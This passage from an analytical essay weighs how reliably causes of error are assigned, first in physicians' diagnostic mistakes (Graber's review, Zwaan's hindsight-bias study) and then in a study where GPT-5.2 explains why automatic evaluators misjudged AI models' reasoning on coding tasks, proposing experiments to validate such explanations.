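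That 3% is a share of the 320 cognitive factors they identified, not of the patients. Roughly ten factors therefore involved inadequate knowledge or skill. A typical case had several factors, so if each of these ten came from a different patient, inadequate knowledge or skill played some part in about one case in ten.

There are good reasons to take the low figure seriously. It comes from trained physicians treating real patients, with the interruptions and incomplete information that a laboratory usually leaves out. Most would have known the main features of common diseases, and an interviewer could ask whether they had. Braun and colleagues, whose students made far more errors through lack of knowledge and skill, suggest that premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) may become more dominant as expertise grows and other causes become less common. On this view, experiments that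 use students or unusually hard cases exaggerate the role of missing knowledge.

The objection is that a gap in knowledge can look like a flaw in reasoning. Mamede and colleagues discuss a case from Graber's review in which a physician wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white-cell count. The count was stable, and the patient had myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder. The reviewers classed the error as giving too much weight to a finding. But the physician may have known of the disorder without knowing that it could cause a high white-cell count, and so would not have thought of it as the cause.

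Hindsight can distort these judgements further. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2017), Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 physicians to identify cognitive biases in eight written cases. The researchers varied the endings so that the same case could suggest a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending suggested a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it suggested an error. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present, with kappa between 0 and 0.044 for individual biases.

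Hindsight of that size would not overturn Graber's result by itself. If it had doubled the number of reasoning flaws and left the number of knowledge gaps unchanged, correcting for it would raise the share of knowledge gaps only from 3% to about 6%. The lack of agreement is a bigger problem because other reviewers might have classified the same cases differently. Correcting for hindsight also cannot reveal a knowledge gap that the record doesn't show. The 3% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that physicians rarely err because they have never heard of the disease, but weak evidence that they rarely lack the particular fact that would have corrected them.

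Researchers could address the dispute more directly by giving physicians a short quiz soon after they see a patient, before anyone knows whether the diagnosis was right. One question would cover the finding that best separates the diagnosis from its main alternative, and the others would keep that question from standing out. If physicians whose diagnoses turned out to be wrong had answered it as well as those whose diagnoses were right, that would support Graber's interpretation.

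### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can review far more misses than a panel of experts. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain the failures of three automatic evaluators that had scored AI models' written reasoning on coding tasks. Human experts had already judged whether each piece of reasoning was correct. Li and colleagues counted a missed error when faulty reasoning scored at or above the midpoint, and a false alarm when sound reasoning scored below it. This gave 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms.

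For each case, GPT-5.2 received the task, the reasoning, the evaluator's detailed assessment and a description of how the evaluator worked, then explained why the evaluator's score differed from the experts'. It extracted labels from these explanations and helped group them into five categories. One category was failure to check claims against evidence such as documentation or the surrounding code, and 85% of the cases in it were missed errors. A person could fail in this way because they lack knowledge or because they don't look up a claim they doubt.

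When people checked a random 65 of the 1,069 cases, they accepted the explanation and labels in 61. Given sampling error, the acceptance rate for the whole set is probably between 85% and 98%. But the people checking knew from the explanations that the evaluator had gone wrong, so their judgements are open to the same hindsight bias as those of Zwaan's physicians. Their acceptance shows that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show that removing the supposed cause would have prevented the miss.

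Some labels may also be based more on the evaluator's description than on the case. GPT-5.2 gave the label "self-generated reference bias" only to SocREval, an evaluator that writes its own answer and compares the reasoning with it. Anyone who had read how SocREval works could suggest that label for almost any of its misses.

The totals are another reason for caution. The benchmark contains 376 pieces of faulty reasoning and 356 sound ones. If each of the three evaluators scored every piece once, they gave low scores to about 37% of the faulty pieces and 34% of the sound ones, so as a group they could barely tell the two apart. A lack of evidence could explain that general weakness, but a particular error may have got through largely by chance, even if someone can give a detailed explanation for it.

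Li and colleagues partly tested the causes by building a new evaluator that could search the web, then removing that ability. On a set of real software problems, the chance that it ranked sound reasoning above faulty reasoning fell from 64% to 48%, where guessing would give 50%. On the other three sets, it fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Removing a correction for ambiguous tasks, another supposed weakness, lowered the chance by at most 3 points on any set. These results support the idea that access to evidence matters, but they come from a different evaluator and don't show whether GPT-5.2 had labelled the misses correctly.

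To validate the labels, researchers could give the original evaluators a search tool and run them again on the 709 missed errors. They would also need a control run without the tool, and examples of sound reasoning to measure false alarms. The label would be informative if the tool helped the evaluators catch 40% of the misses labelled as lacking evidence but only 10% of the others. If they caught 25% of each group, the label would not help anyone choose a remedy, even if the explanations sounded convincing.

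Researchers could also create misses whose cause they already know. They would find errors that an evaluator reliably catches with a certain document and reliably misses without it, and mix these with errors it misses for other reasons, such as too small a reasoning budget. GPT-5.2 would then have to name the cause of each miss without being told what help had been withheld. The same test would work for a panel of physicians.
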